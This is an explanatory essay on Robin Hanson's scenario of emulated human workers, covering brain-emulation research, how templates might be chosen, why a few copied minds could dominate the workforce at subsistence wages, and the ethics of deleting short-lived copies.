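# Mass copying of digital workers from a few selected templates

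## Emulated workers, templates and copies

A brain emulation is software that reproduces the working of a particular scanned brain closely enough to behave as that person would. Nobody has emulated a human brain, but economists and philosophers have written a good deal about what would follow if somebody did, because anyone who had an emulation that could do a job could copy it like any other file. An employer with an emulation of one excellent accountant could run ten thousand copies of her. The choice of whom to copy would therefore matter a great deal. If copies of a few people came to do most of the world's work, billions of workers would put up with what those few people would put up with, and would mind being switched off as much as they would.

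The economist Robin Hanson has given the fullest account of such a world. The short paper *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) made the argument when the usual word was "upload". The book *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) developed it at length and shortened "emulation" to "em".

### What an emulation would be, and what exists

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation reproduces a brain's outputs, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causal process that generates them, at some chosen level of biological detail. For example, a language model trained on somebody's diary would most likely invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, whereas an emulation would either find the memory or report that there was none. The difference would matter to an employer because most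 jobs eventually involve a situation that no record of the worker covers.

To make an emulation, researchers would have to record a brain's activity, map its wiring and build a model that fits both. Present mapping methods destroy the brain. Technicians preserve it chemically after death, cut it into slices often only tens of nanometres thick, and photograph the slices under an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The biological person whose brain is mapped is called the "original", and with these methods no original is left to compare with the copy.

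So far researchers have complete wiring maps only for small animals, such as a roundworm with 302 neurons and a fruit fly with about 140,000. A human brain has roughly 86 billion. The largest piece of human brain mapped in comparable detail is about one cubic millimetre of cortex, and at the time of the survey researchers had fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 identified cells. According to a review led by Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick, described in The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*, nobody can observe one living human brain closely enough to know what should go into the model, so more computing power would not close the gap.

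Claims of successful brain emulation concern flies, and even these are in dispute. The startup Eon Systems says it has connected an emulation of a whole fruit fly brain to a simulated body, but according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, it had not yet released the new part of the work, the link between brain and body. Later demonstrations used a newly published map of the male fly's nervous system, and in one, a virtual fly played a video game. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined how the demonstrations worked and wrote that "we have not uploaded flies". The maker of the game demonstration had himself said that it was overtrained on a single music track.

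Not every "digital twin" is an emulation. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people. The model would not emulate any particular person, and MRI, one of its two imaging methods, cannot make out single neurons. Estimates of when human brain emulation will arrive are little more than informed opinion. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, written after a year of work on the question, puts the first human brain on a computer "likely in the next few decades". Hanson guesses it will happen within a century or so.

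### Why copying comes before redesign

A programmer who understands the language a program is written in can port it, or move it to a new machine, without knowing how the program works. Hanson thinks that brains will be ported in the same way. Scientists would need a good model of how each small unit (a synapse, cell or cluster of cells) changes state when its neighbours signal to it, and a record of which units connect to which. They would not need to know how the whole arrangement produces legal judgement or ambition.

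Redesigning the mind would require that knowledge, so the central technical assumption of Hanson's book is that employers will be able to copy emulations at will but not to reorganise them usefully "beyond a limited set of tweaks". Every worker they can get in this scenario therefore originates from a particular human.

The gap between learning to copy minds and learning to modify them may be shorter than Hanson supposes, because the research needed for copying would presumably also teach people something about altering minds. The low-level models would have to be very good. In his 1994 paper, Hanson supposed that a nearly adequate emulation, with the hormonal regulation of emotion slightly wrong, would probably go mad or attempt suicide. Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody yet knows which biological details a faithful emulation requires. To help find out, they propose systematically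 switching neurons on and off in small animals and observing what changes. Hanson also expects the gap to close, and in his account the era of uploads ends once people can modify minds substantially.

The scenario also assumes that other forms of AI have not already taken the jobs. In his book, Hanson assumes AI is less than halfway to human abilities when emulations arrive. He based a similar premise in his 1994 paper on an impression from nine years in AI research, and added that many AI researchers disagreed. This forecast now looks doubtful, but the arguments about selection don't depend on it, because they concern what employers would do if they had minds they could copy but not rewrite.

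### From one lawyer to a thousand instances

Hanson's example in 1994 was a contract lawyer, and somebody makes a choice at each step of the process she goes through.

To become a template, a person must first be chosen for scanning. As long as scanning destroys the brain, Hanson expects the people scanned to be at the peak of their careers, and younger people, who learn better, to be scanned later. He also thought that many of the earliest might be cryonics patients (people frozen after death in the hope of revival), because legal permission to dissect their brains could be easier to get. If scanning is expensive and copying is cheap, the first few dozen minds may gain experience and a track record that latecomers cannot match, and copies of them might fill almost every kind of job.

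The scan produces a stored mind, which becomes a template when anyone makes working copies from it. A template can also be a state saved later, after the emulation has gained experience. Suppose the lawyer's emulation spends two years learning shipping law. Hanson estimates that emulations could afford to archive themselves every five minutes of their own time, which would produce about 210,000 saved states over the two years. Her employer can keep the state from the end of the course, or from a morning when she had slept well and was in good spirits. It can also send several copies through different courses and keep whichever turns out best. Hanson expects employers to want wide variation among trainees but very little among workers. Age limits which states are useful, because he assumes that brains grow inflexible with experience and that within a few subjective centuries an emulation can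 no longer compete with younger ones. He estimates that most working emulations will have a subjective age of fifty or more.

Copying a mind means reading its state from one machine and writing it to another. Each running copy is an instance, and all instances descended from one original, through any template, form a copy clan. Two instances are identical when copied, then diverge as their experiences differ. In the online summary of their survey, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human-scale simulation needs one to three petabytes of memory and about ten billion billion operations a second, so the scenario assumes that hardware has become far cheaper than it is now.

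Law and security determine who decides how many copies are made. The lawyer in Hanson's example agrees to a copy if she thinks its life would be worth living on the wages it could earn. A clan might decide for its members and ration copies to keep up their price. A thief who stole one copy could make more without anyone's consent, and Hanson imagines such a copy becoming millions of slaves tortured into working.

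Finally, somebody decides when an instance stops. Hanson calls an instance that exists for a short task a spur. In his book, spurs start at the beginning of the working day and have ended or retired by its close. Retired spurs keep running, but very slowly and therefore very cheaply. Ending or retiring spurs cuts costs by a factor of two or three, but loses whatever they would have learnt from the task. He expects spurs to do most of the work, many of them on tasks that take about an hour of their time.

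In a hypothetical example, a firm runs a thousand instances of the lawyer at a time. A hundred are long-lived, and nine hundred are spurs, which the firm starts each morning from the same stored state and deletes in the evening. In a year of 250 working days, the firm starts and deletes 225,000 spurs, all with the same initial memories and the same attitude to their own ending. Anyone who wants to add up how such workers fare must first decide whether to count the thousand positions or every instance that fills them during the year.

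### Choosing, designing, and on what grounds

An employer choosing a template can only pick from the existing range of human minds, and the people chosen had formed their characters before any employer took an interest in them. Someone who designs a mind alters what it wants and is responsible for those wants. Philosophers who write about servants made to enjoy serving mostly discuss design, and their conclusions don't apply to choosing templates without further argument.

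Hanson expects investors to select templates by looking for "the few capable people with the most extreme and pliable values". He also mentions cruder methods, the equivalent of drugs or even torture, which an experimenter could try repeatedly from an identical starting point until one worked. He does not recommend this, though he thinks someone would do it if it were effective. He suspects that ordinary human values vary enough to make it unnecessary.

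The line between choice and design is not always sharp. An employer might send each of a hundred copies through a different training course and keep the one that came out most compliant. This counts as choice on the definition above, because the employer edits nobody and picks among minds that exist. But it is the kind of choice closest to design, because the employer also produced the whole range it picks from, and with enough rounds it might get most of what a designer could give it.

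Employers might choose a worker to copy for any of four traits, which are easy to confuse because the word "suitable" covers them all. An able worker does the job well. A docile worker does as she is told without complaint or resistance. Loyalty, in this debate, chiefly means loyalty to one's own copies, meaning a readiness to put the clan's interests before those of the single instance. A worker is tolerant of disposability if she does not mind, or minds little, being deleted when the task is done.

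Each of these traits can occur without the others. A brilliant surgeon may be impossible to manage. A docile clerk may follow every instruction and still dread being deleted at the end of the day, and may even obey because of that dread. Loyalty to the clan could make workers less obedient to an employer, since a thousand instances who trust one another completely are well placed to go on strike. An instance may also argue with every order but care little about being deleted. Hanson expects ems to be smart, gritty, conscientious and agreeable, among other traits. Agreeableness overlaps with docility, so evidence that employers like agreeable workers would not by itself show which trait they were selecting for.

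### The assumption that instances have experiences

The economics does not require an emulation to feel anything, only to do the work, respond to pay or orders, and behave as the original would have. Hanson grants that some people will doubt that an upload feels anything, but replies that it must act as if it feels, so many people will believe it does. His prediction leaves open whether they would be right. Neuroscience does not currently settle the question. Zanichelli and colleagues leave consciousness out of their survey, and Mineault's remark that virtual fly brains are not conscious is about today's models, which he does not consider uploads.

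Most of the debate about these workers rests on the assumption that each instance has its own experiences. Bryan Caplan, an economist and one of Hanson's chief critics on this subject, rejects this assumption. Every claim about the welfare of emulated workers depends on it, including the claim that their lives go well. If Caplan is right, the 225,000 deleted spurs lost nothing and the hundred long-lived lawyers enjoy nothing, but the predictions about who fills the jobs would not change.

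Hanson expects selection among emulated workers to favour the most able, people who work very hard and value being alive even when life is hard or short. Caplan expects owners to pick the most docile, who will do whatever they are told. A third view is that the clans that prevail will be those with the members most loyal to their own copies, willing even to sacrifice a single instance for the good of the rest.

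## Why a few originals might supply most of the workforce

The three views differ on which people employers would copy, but they all assume employers would copy only a few. The argument for that assumption requires only that copying is cheap, competition is open, and a handful of people are willing to let copies of themselves work for low pay.

### The contract lawyer's decision

Hanson begins with an emulated contract lawyer who doesn't care whether there are more people like her. Somebody offers to pay for a copy. She would keep her job, her spouse and her paintings, and the copy would start with only her memories and training. She agrees if the copy's life would be worth living on a contract lawyer's wages.

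Next he supposes there is no benefactor. If contract lawyers earn well above her minimum, a copy could borrow the price of its own hardware, repay the loan from its wages and still be glad to exist. The lawyer herself might provide the money, or investors might, though they might prefer a share of the copy's earnings to a plain loan. So she can make copies even if she has no savings. Finally he supposes that she cares about having copies. She might enjoy their company and dislike the extra competition for work. These feelings change the income at which she would agree to be copied, but she would still agree at some income.

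As an invented example, suppose that each copy of a contract lawyer costs 1.00 an hour to run, including loan repayments, and that she wants another 0.20 for comforts. While contract lawyers earn 50 an hour, she and each of her copies have every reason to make another, because they all have the same minimum. Every new copy adds to the supply of contract lawyers and pushes the wage down a little, until it reaches 1.20 and the copying stops. A rival who wants at least 1.50 stopped copying himself when the wage fell to that level, and now has to leave the trade or work for less than he thinks makes life worthwhile. By then there are more contract lawyers than ever, but many of the earlier ones have lost their jobs, and a large fraction of those at work are copies of the same woman.

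Hanson admits that most emulated lawyers might reject this reasoning. The process would continue anyway, because those who accept the reasoning can supply all the copies the market will take. His argument requires only that there be too many of them to conspire to keep wages high.

Emulations would also take over trades that none of them has trained in, but more slowly. If the wage covers an emulation's minimum plus the cost of learning the trade, somebody will lend it the money to learn. Early emulations would have poor bodies or none, so Hanson expects janitors to keep their jobs longer than programmers.

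The wages in his argument are per piece of work, so ability matters as well as willingness to accept low pay. If an hour of running costs *h*, the instance wants *m* on top, and it drafts *q* contracts in the hour, then the lowest price it will accept for a contract is (*h* + *m*)/*q*. The clan with the lowest price takes over the trade. A lawyer can reach a low price by working fast or by wanting little, and the argument so far doesn't determine which kind of person would win. Caplan makes a similar complaint on Econlib (2016), writing that the entire analysis "hinges on which people get emulated" and that no standard academic theory predicts who they would be.

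### What a one per cent difference does at subsistence wages

In a book passage quoted in Caplan's Econlib review, Hanson describes wages falling to near the full cost of the hardware that runs the worker. Economists call such wages Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that wages fall to near subsistence when population can grow faster than output. For an emulation, a subsistence wage just covers the cost of running an instance. Hanson expects almost all wages to be within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities by the time 1,000 scanned humans are competing for jobs and employers can make 1,000 useful small adjustments to them. He adds that workers on this pay need not suffer hunger, pain or sickness.

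Suppose two clans, A and B, can do the same job. An instance of either costs 1.00 an hour to run and will work for that amount. An instance of A makes 100 units an hour and an instance of B makes 101. B can copy itself until it has served every buyer, so competition among B's instances pushes the price of a unit down to 1/101, or about 0.0099. At that price an instance of B just covers its running costs, while an instance of A earns 100/101, or about 0.99, an hour and falls about one per cent short. A can't cut its running costs to close the gap, because they are already at the minimum. Nobody will lend money to start new instances of A, and as the existing ones run out of funds, copies of B replace them.

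A typist today who is one per cent slower than her colleague might earn one per cent less, but she keeps her job. Her pay is far above what it costs to keep her alive, so she can absorb the loss, and her colleague doesn't have enough hours in the week to do all the typing. Cheap copying would remove the limit on the colleague's hours, and competition among the copies would push pay down until the slower typist could no longer absorb the loss. Hanson drew the same conclusion in Gizmodo's *What Will Life Be Like When Digital Brains Outnumber Humans*: an employer could train one emulation as a lawyer and make a billion copies, so small gains in efficiency would displace far more workers than they do now.

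The factor of four leaves some slack, however. If B's instances insisted on 3.00 an hour, A could match their price by accepting 2.97. The one per cent difference shuts A out of the work only when A cannot accept a lower wage.

Sherwin Rosen described a milder form of this effect in *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), where small differences in talent sometimes lead to enormous differences in income. He attributed this partly to customers not accepting several mediocre performances in place of one excellent one. He also pointed to technology, which lets a singer sell a recording to a million people with the same effort as to a hundred. Textbooks work the same way. A commenter on Max Daniel and Benjamin Todd's Effective Altruism Forum post *How much does performance differ between people* noted that almost nobody buys the tenth-best economics textbook, whereas a local landscaping company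 can do without the world's best landscaper.

In Rosen's model, the best worker's time still sets a limit. A recording can reach everyone, but a surgeon has to be in the room, so patients go to someone else when her schedule is full. Another commenter on the same post attributed the extreme results in some occupations less to the complexity of the work than to how easily its product can be reproduced. Any number of people can read the same paper, for example, while one cook can serve only so many. If that is right, emulation would extend the superstar effect to nearly every job, because employers could copy the workers themselves.

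Unlike Rosen's superstar, who gets rich because there is only one of her, an emulated superstar would have her pay held down by competition from her own copies. In the passage Caplan quotes, Hanson expects most of the extra pay for being smart, healthy or pretty to disappear, because even the most skilled emulations could be as plentiful as any others. Employers who now economise on lawyers because they are expensive would hire more of them and fewer janitors.

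### How much more the best workers produce

The gap between top and average workers is smaller when measured by output than by success. Daniel and Todd cite a large meta-analysis of simpler jobs, such as cook and mail carrier, in which the top one per cent of workers produce 3 to 3.7 per cent of total output, so on average each produces three to four times the mean. One commenter suspected that the true advantage in such jobs was smaller. He multiplied two normally distributed factors, each spread out like IQ scores, and found that the top one per cent accounted for only 1.6 per cent of the total.

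At the other extreme, the top one per cent of authors on the *New York Times* bestseller list stay on it more than 25 times as long as the median author there. Several commenters objected that this measures success rather than ability, because a few titles win nearly all the sales, and a slightly better author with a slightly better marketing team can take most of the market. This matters for copying because an employer who copies a novelist gets her ability to write but may not get the luck that made her famous.

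Hanson's *Boost For Being Best*, a draft of new text for the paperback edition of his book, estimates how far ahead the best worker would be. He assumes that productivity varies between people as wages do now, in a log-normal distribution, so its logarithm follows a bell curve. In ten billion draws from a bell curve, the highest is on average about 6.4 standard deviations above the mean. The second is about 0.147 standard deviations below the highest, and the third another 0.075 below that. In terms of productivity, the best person in the world at a task produces four to five times as much as the median person, but only a little over three per cent more than the second best and five per cent more than the third.

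His figures imply a standard deviation of about 0.23 on the logarithmic scale. At that spread, the top one per cent of workers would produce less than two per cent of all output, a smaller share than in the meta-analysis of cooks and mail carriers. Fairly ordinary variation across a very large number of people is therefore enough to support the argument for concentration, because it leaves a gap at the top three times as wide as the one that drove A out of business.

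Hanson thinks the true gaps are probably wider. Most real distributions have thicker tails than the bell curve, and age limits shrink the pool of suitable people, which increases the average gap between the best of them. He also mentions that over 11 years each of the five richest people on Earth was on average about ten per cent richer than the next. That is weak evidence about productivity, since fortunes compound and depend heavily on luck.

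An employer would have to detect a difference of three per cent, which is often hopeless with ordinary workers. If a person's output varies by 20 per cent from day to day for reasons unrelated to ability, a one-day trial of two candidates shows almost nothing. With copies, an employer could collect 10,000 working days from each clan, reducing the error on each average to about 0.2 per cent. But such trials can only compare people who have already been scanned. The person who would make the world's best contract lawyer may never have studied law, and early employers would have little chance of finding her.

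### How many clans would dominate

Hanson's estimates of how many clans would supply most of the workforce vary somewhat. His blog post *The Future of Inequality*, which predates his book *The Age of Em*, says most emulations come from "a few hundred well-known clans". In the book, the summary of the chapter containing the section "Clan Concentration" says most wages go to the 1,000 most productive clans. Reason's review of the book, *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, reports that only a few hundred to a thousand people would be uploaded at all. That is a different claim, because if only a thousand people are ever scanned, their clans do all the work by definition, whereas a thousand clans among a million would have to outcompete the rest to win most of it.

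The blog post bases its estimate on how the sizes of other groups vary. Many of them follow a power law, in which the share of groups larger than some size *s* is proportional to *s*^(−α), where α is the tail power. Only *r* groups are at least as large as the *r*-th largest, so the size of that group is proportional to *r*^(−1/α). When α is smaller, size falls more steeply with rank, and the largest groups hold more of the total. With a million clans, the shares are as follows.

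| Tail power α | Largest clan | Top 300 clans | Top 1,000 clans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05% | 2% | 3% |
| 1 | 7% | 44% | 52% |
| 0.7 | 34% | 93% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 99.8% | 99.9% |

The exponent therefore matters a great deal. Hanson puts it at about 2 for families and about 1 for cities, nations and firms. He attributes the difference to coordination. People who share a surname mostly succeed or fail separately, whereas the parts of a firm succeed or fail together. Copies of one person could share a reputation and a government, so he expects clans to resemble firms more than families. He also thinks people may prefer to deal with a few hundred "types" they know well, which would further favor the common clans.

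For evidence of exponents below 1, Hanson relies on a study of brands. It covered 506 food brands in 48 categories, sold in one large urban market in the southwestern United States, and 665 sporting goods brands in 43 categories, sold across the country. The exponent was below 1 in 83 per cent of the categories with a statistically significant estimate, and no brand had more than 75 per cent of its market. Hanson expects a few clans to dominate each occupation, as a few firms now dominate each product category.

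The brand study is weak evidence for a claim about a million clans. It left out brands with less than one per cent of their market, so it doesn't cover the many small competitors, and no category could contain more than a hundred brands. A brand's market share also depends on shelf space and advertising, which have no close equivalent when comparing two lawyers' output.

The blog post itself gives a reason to expect a higher exponent for the workforce as a whole. Firms are highly concentrated within each category, with a tail power of around one half, but the tail power for all firms together is close to 1. Hanson infers that firms do badly when they try to handle too many categories. If the same is true of clans and occupations, each occupation could have its own few dominant clans while the top 300 clans overall held less than half of all jobs. He also thinks that probably no clan would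 hold more than a third of all jobs. On a strict power law with a million clans, that limit would rule out an exponent much below 0.7.

The top 300 clans would supply 93 per cent of the workforce if α were 0.7 and 44 per cent if it were 1. At 0.95 they would supply just over half, so "a few hundred" is a reasonable reading of the analogy, but it is sensitive to small changes in the analogy. The share also depends on how many clans there are. If all ten billion people had a clan and α were 1, the top 300 would supply only 27 per cent. It is safer to predict that a workforce of trillions would come mostly from some thousands of people or fewer, provided that clans compete at least as unequally as firms do now.

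In *Variations*, a later chapter of the book, Hanson expects the top clans to slowly gain a larger fraction of jobs and capital. Employers keep learning which clans are best at which jobs, new adjustments to minds suit some clans more than others, and some clans happen to accumulate more wealth.

### What would limit the concentration

The example of A and B has only one job, but a real economy has many. A clan that comes second at contract law may be the best at drafting wills. The number of clans that survive would depend on the number of distinct jobs and on how far ability at one carries over to others. With a thousand occupations and three clans in each, at most 3,000 clans would have work, or fewer if the same quick learners won in several fields. That is far more than a few dozen, but still a tiny fraction of the people alive.

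Some work also needs people who think differently from one another. Hanson conceded in 1994 that a large family of copies might be at a disadvantage in trades that depend on creativity. He thought copying suited contract law better, because standardised workers can build a reputation together. But an employer can get some variety without hiring from many clans. In Hanson's book, employers usually copy whole teams, whose members tend to have different thinking styles and sources of information. A firm could copy a design team drawn from six clans a million times. Each team would contain six points of view, but the entire industry would have only the same six. That might be enough for designing kitchens, but it would be worse for scientific research, where a field gains from having many groups that try different approaches.

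Hanson suggested in the 1994 paper that members of a million-copy family would try even harder to be different. He compared them with identical twins, who he said differ more when they live together than when they grow up apart. Even so, the copies all start with the same abilities and the same gaps in knowledge.

Those gaps give employers another reason to use more than one clan. Suppose a reviewer overlooks one faulty clause in twenty. Two reviewers whose oversights are unrelated will both miss only one in 400, but two copies with the same blind spot may both miss nearly one in twenty, in which case the second review is almost worthless. An employer would gladly pay one per cent more for a second reviewer from a different clan. Favouritism would add to the problem. Hanson expects nepotism to be harder to manage within clans than it is within families now, and few people would trust an audit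 by a copy of the accountant. But an employer can deal with both problems by hiring from two or three good clans, so the clan that ranks fiftieth still gets no work.

Training costs mostly help clans that are already large. Hanson compares trained emulations with software, where a firm spends heavily on the first copy and recovers the money by selling later copies for more than they cost to make. Suppose learning a trade takes 10,000 hours of running time. If a clan then supplies 100 instances that each work for 10,000 hours, training adds one per cent to its costs, which would cancel B's advantage over A if A were already trained. The cost is negligible when spread over a million instances. An established clan could therefore hold off a slightly better newcomer in a trade with a hundred jobs, but not in one with a million. At first the newcomer would also have to learn much of the job by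 working alongside colleagues, which would slow the takeover.

The essayist Gwern Branwen reaches a related conclusion about biological clones in *What If Everyone Was A Clone?*. In his thought experiment, clans settle into particular occupations over many lifetimes because they are cheaper to train and to recruit reliably. Teachers who have taught thousands of nearly identical pupils know in advance what the next one will misunderstand. Much of this knowledge works only for the clan that gathered it, so rivals can't easily use it. The essay is speculative, and its clones have to grow up and go to school. The same advantage should be stronger for emulations, because their employers can test a lesson repeatedly on the same mind in the same state.

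In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes the copying argument about trained AI models. He argues that people focus too much on how intelligent each AI worker might be and too little on what a firm could do by copying it. A firm could invest heavily in one AI worker with the skills and tacit knowledge of its best engineer or manager, then run as many copies as it had computers for. The economics of training are the same as in Hanson's case, but a developer can retrain a model that falls short, whereas Hanson's employers have to find another person.

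Those who start first also accumulate more experience. Hanson predicted that a few dozen early uploads might take almost every kind of job if either scanning a brain costs far more than copying an emulation, or hardware is already so cheap that the first emulations can run very fast and gain a great deal of experience before any others arrive. He concluded that delay would increase inequality, because computers would keep getting cheaper in the meantime, and that anyone who wanted a fairer transition should prefer an earlier one.

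His later work gives reasons to expect the early clans' lead to fade. *The Future of Inequality* cites his earlier finding that early adopters gained less from each big economic transition than from the one before, partly because people had become better at sharing information. The first people scanned would also be older than those scanned later, and so closer to the age at which a mind becomes inflexible. An early clan can restart from its archived scan, but that scan is of somebody in mid-career. A few dozen clans might well dominate the first years, when there are hardly any others, and then lose ground as their competitors scan more people.

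Governments could also intervene. Hanson expected voters to react strongly to competition from "machine-people", and thought some countries might ban uploading or copying. A ban in one country would only move the industry to another, and he thinks strong global limits on copying would need a level of surveillance that is hard to manage. He preferred a tax on uploads and copies, with the proceeds going to the people who lose out. A flat tax per copy would slow the growth of the workforce without making it more varied, since it adds the same amount to A's and B's costs, so B still wins. A cap on copies per original would directly increase variety. With ten billion jobs and a limit of a million copies each, at least 10,000 clans would have to share the work.

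Finally, clans might restrict their own numbers to keep wages up, but competition from the next-best clan limits how high wages can go. If B's instances all agreed to charge just under 1/100 a unit, each would earn almost 1.01 an hour, but at any higher price A could return to the market. In *Boost For Being Best*, Hanson calculates that a lead of three per cent would give the best clan about 20 minutes of extra leisure in a ten-hour day. If the best two clans agreed on wages and competed only with the third, the best could take 30 minutes and the second 10. Such an agreement keeps the second clan in work but doesn't help clans ranked far below it.

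The agreement would be hard to enforce even within one clan. An instance that faces deletion unless it finds work has a strong reason to accept less than the clan's rate, and every instance that does so lowers the wage for the others. Hanson answers that a clan that can't coordinate its wages will fail to recover what it spent on training and marketing, and will drop out of the market. The remaining clans would be those that can stop their members from underbidding each other.

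## The view that selection favours able people who value their lives

Hanson expects the winning clans to work fast and want little. In his account, employers copy whoever produces the most output per unit of running cost, and they do not particularly value obedience. If he is right, the most productive people alive today are the best guide to who would fill the jobs.

### What productive people are like

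Hanson expects emulations to be smart, gritty, conscientious, mindful, extraverted, agreeable and not neurotic, because people with those traits get more done. For the same reason he expects them to be married, to be religious and to rise early. Their lives would centre on work, and they would perhaps work twelve hours of each subjective day. They would be about as elite as today's billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists.

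Hanson makes such predictions by assuming that research findings about today's workers will hold for copies of them. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) quotes several examples. Mental performance falls by about 0.1 per cent a minute as people tire and recovers by about 1 per cent a minute as they rest, so he infers that employers will design many tasks to last about an hour. Painters who work by experiment tend to do their best work between the ages of 46 and 52, and those who start from a concept between 24 and 34, so he infers that most working emulations will be near the peak age for their job.

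*Who Does Well in Life?* (Duckworth, Weir and colleagues, 2012) compared adults' personality and cognitive ability with their income, wealth and life satisfaction. It found that conscientious people did better both financially and in how they felt.

Such findings are averages over large groups, and the em economy might draw on only a few hundred people. One reader of Hanson's book objected that with so few originals, individual peculiarities would matter more than general trends. That is partly right. Suppose a trait has a weak correlation of 0.2 with productivity. The most productive of ten billion workers would be 6.4 standard deviations above the mean in productivity and, on average, about 1.3 above the mean in the trait, which is higher than nine people in ten. Even weak correlations can therefore be used to predict what the very best workers are like on average. But the best workers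 in different occupations would still vary in the trait almost as much as people do now. About one in ten would have less of it than the average person, and if one of these supplied millions of workers, her peculiarities would matter a great deal.

Agreeableness is the least certain trait on Hanson's list. Gensowski (2018) found that conscientious and extraverted men earned more over their careers, but agreeable men earned less, with the largest effects between the ages of 40 and 60, around the age Hanson expects most working emulations to feel. If agreeable people earn less because they produce less, the trait doesn't belong on his list, but if they produce as much and ask for less, employers would be especially keen to copy them. We can't tell which is true from earnings alone. Hanson also expects workers to be agreeable because people become more agreeable as they get older, and most emulations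 would be old in subjective terms.

He accepts that employers already reward compliance. In *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, an interview with the writer Andy Fitch, he said that people became more docile during the farming era and that large organisations have since taken this further. Those who succeed now often went to the top schools and got there by doing what they were told. He expects emulations to be even more willing to fit into an organisation, and probably less creative. But in the same interview he said that the first emulations would be copies of the most productive people, in occupations with many customers, such as software engineering and law. He thinks employers reward conformity because it makes people useful to large organisations, which is different from saying that owners would look for it first.

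### How falling wages change what workers want

Few people who would make productive emulations are willing to work for subsistence wages now, as Hanson conceded in 1994. But he argued that copying would continue after wages stopped being comfortable, because a changing mix of workers would change the typical worker's values.

This selection is slow among biological humans. The Hutterites, a religious group in the United States, averaged nine children per family for a century. A minority like that could eventually outnumber everyone else, but the world changes much faster than they multiply, and children may reject their parents' values. An emulation can have as many copies as somebody will pay for, and each starts with exactly her values. As wages drop, one clan after another stops making copies, and those that accept the lowest wages continue. The average attitude can therefore change without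 anyone changing her mind. Soon the dominant values are those of the few capable people willing to work for the least, who value life even when it is hard.

Investors would speed up this selection. A borrower who would still be glad to exist on very low pay is more likely to repay the loan that bought her hardware, so lenders with foresight would look for such people in advance rather than wait for the others to drop out. Hanson expects them to look for pliable values as well as extreme ones. After the first round of selection, values can change further only by drifting with age or adjusting to extreme circumstances, so people who adjust easily would be worth more to investors than those who merely accept low pay now.

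He expected that, over many generations of copying, the clans that grew would be those whose choices brought the highest long-term financial return, not those whose members wanted to be as poor as possible. Emulations who were reluctant to copy themselves would fall behind. Those who copied themselves wildly because they liked having copies around would become numerous for a while and then lose out too. Leisure would survive to the extent that rested workers produced more, and workers would give up comforts that didn't pay for themselves. He thought the desire for children might be the hardest to change, although children would usually be a poor investment.

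This is less reassuring than it may sound, because the things that make a life good need not give anyone a competitive advantage. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes scenarios in which unchecked competition keeps producing complex and intelligent organisation while gradually eliminating the forms of life worth caring about. Hanson expects a milder result, in which minds are too complex for anyone to remove a major human capacity, but inclinations towards art, sex or parenting might well weaken.

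The questions Hanson suggested to readers who hoped to be copied were about how much they would value a hard and alien life, how quickly they could learn new skills, and whether they could get along with people like themselves, not about taking orders.

### Deletion and the forgotten party

Some profitable work would require copies who were likely to be deleted. Hanson imagined a case where making a copy might be very profitable, but the copy would most likely fail, run out of money and lose its hardware. Many people would refuse because they would regard this as death. Others would think it not much worse than having been too drunk to remember a party. They would lose only what the copy had experienced since it was made.

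Suppose a clan starts a hundred copies, each costing 1.00 to run. Ninety fail and end, and ten succeed and earn 15.00 each, so the clan spends 100 and receives 150. A clan that counted each ending as a further loss of 1.00 would weigh 190 against the same 150 and turn the work down. If the first clan finds four such opportunities in a row and reinvests everything, it ends with about five times its starting money and can run about five times as many copies. Its attitude to deletion spreads with those copies, although nobody wanted that attitude for its own sake.

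The first clan can be relaxed about each copy because it has a hundred. It can't be as relaxed about its total wealth, since a clan that staked everything on one venture would sooner or later be ruined. Hanson makes the same distinction in a footnote. A clan with the winning values would be roughly neutral about risk in the long run, but over any short period it would consider halving its wealth as bad as doubling it was good.

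Spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three, which is far more than the three per cent by which the best worker in the world might lead the second best. On the bell curve of ability that Hanson uses to estimate that lead, more than three million people in ten billion are at least half as productive as the best. If the best worker refused to work as a spur, any of them who agreed to do so could match or undercut her in work suited to spurs. For such jobs, employers might therefore do better to select people first by their attitude to ending and then by ability.

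A spur can also retire to a slower speed instead of being deleted, which reduces the cost of running it roughly in proportion. In Fitch's interview, Hanson says that people who are indignant about erasing spurs often stop objecting when he describes retirement instead. He thinks they are too easily satisfied, because emulations would resent being slowed down and see it as a failure. He compares slow retirees to ghosts, who don't know what is going on and whom everyone else ignores.

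If retirement were free, people who dreaded deletion could take the same jobs as people who accepted it, so there would be little selection for tolerance of deletion. The firm with a thousand lawyers starts and ends 225,000 spurs in a year of its own time. Hanson expects emulations typically to run at a thousand times human speed, so a spur that retired to ordinary human speed would cost a thousandth as much as a working one. By the end of the year, the retired spurs would cost as much as another 225 workers. A rival whose spurs accepted deletion would save all of that. If the spurs retired to a hundredth of human speed, they would cost only as much as about two workers. But Hanson expects the em era to last only a year or two of calendar time, and a retiree at that speed would experience between four and seven days of it. Clans could therefore offer spurs a short retirement very cheaply,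 but offering a long one would put them at a disadvantage to clans that offered none.

Hanson expects emulations to describe a spur's ending as something they choose not to remember, and to avoid the word "death". Slate Star Codex points out that his prediction doesn't depend on whether they would be right. At least some people would think this way and volunteer for the short tasks, and they would outcompete the others.

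### Whether these would be good lives

Hanson thinks most digital workers would have lives worth living. In passages quoted on Econlib, he writes that they could be spared hunger, pain, sickness, exhaustion, grime and sudden death. Automation would take over much of the dull work, leaving most jobs at least modestly challenging. They would have excellent entertainment in their free time and a comfortable retirement when they could no longer compete. They would be poor, but so would nearly everyone they knew, and he thinks poverty hurts less when it doesn't mark a person as inferior.

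An employer could also give workers some of the benefit of a holiday without paying for many holidays. Slate Star Codex describes an emulation who is on holiday every day and makes a thousand copies of herself each morning. The copies work for 24 hours and are then deleted. Each remembers a life of constant leisure and starts work in good spirits, but never gets another day off.

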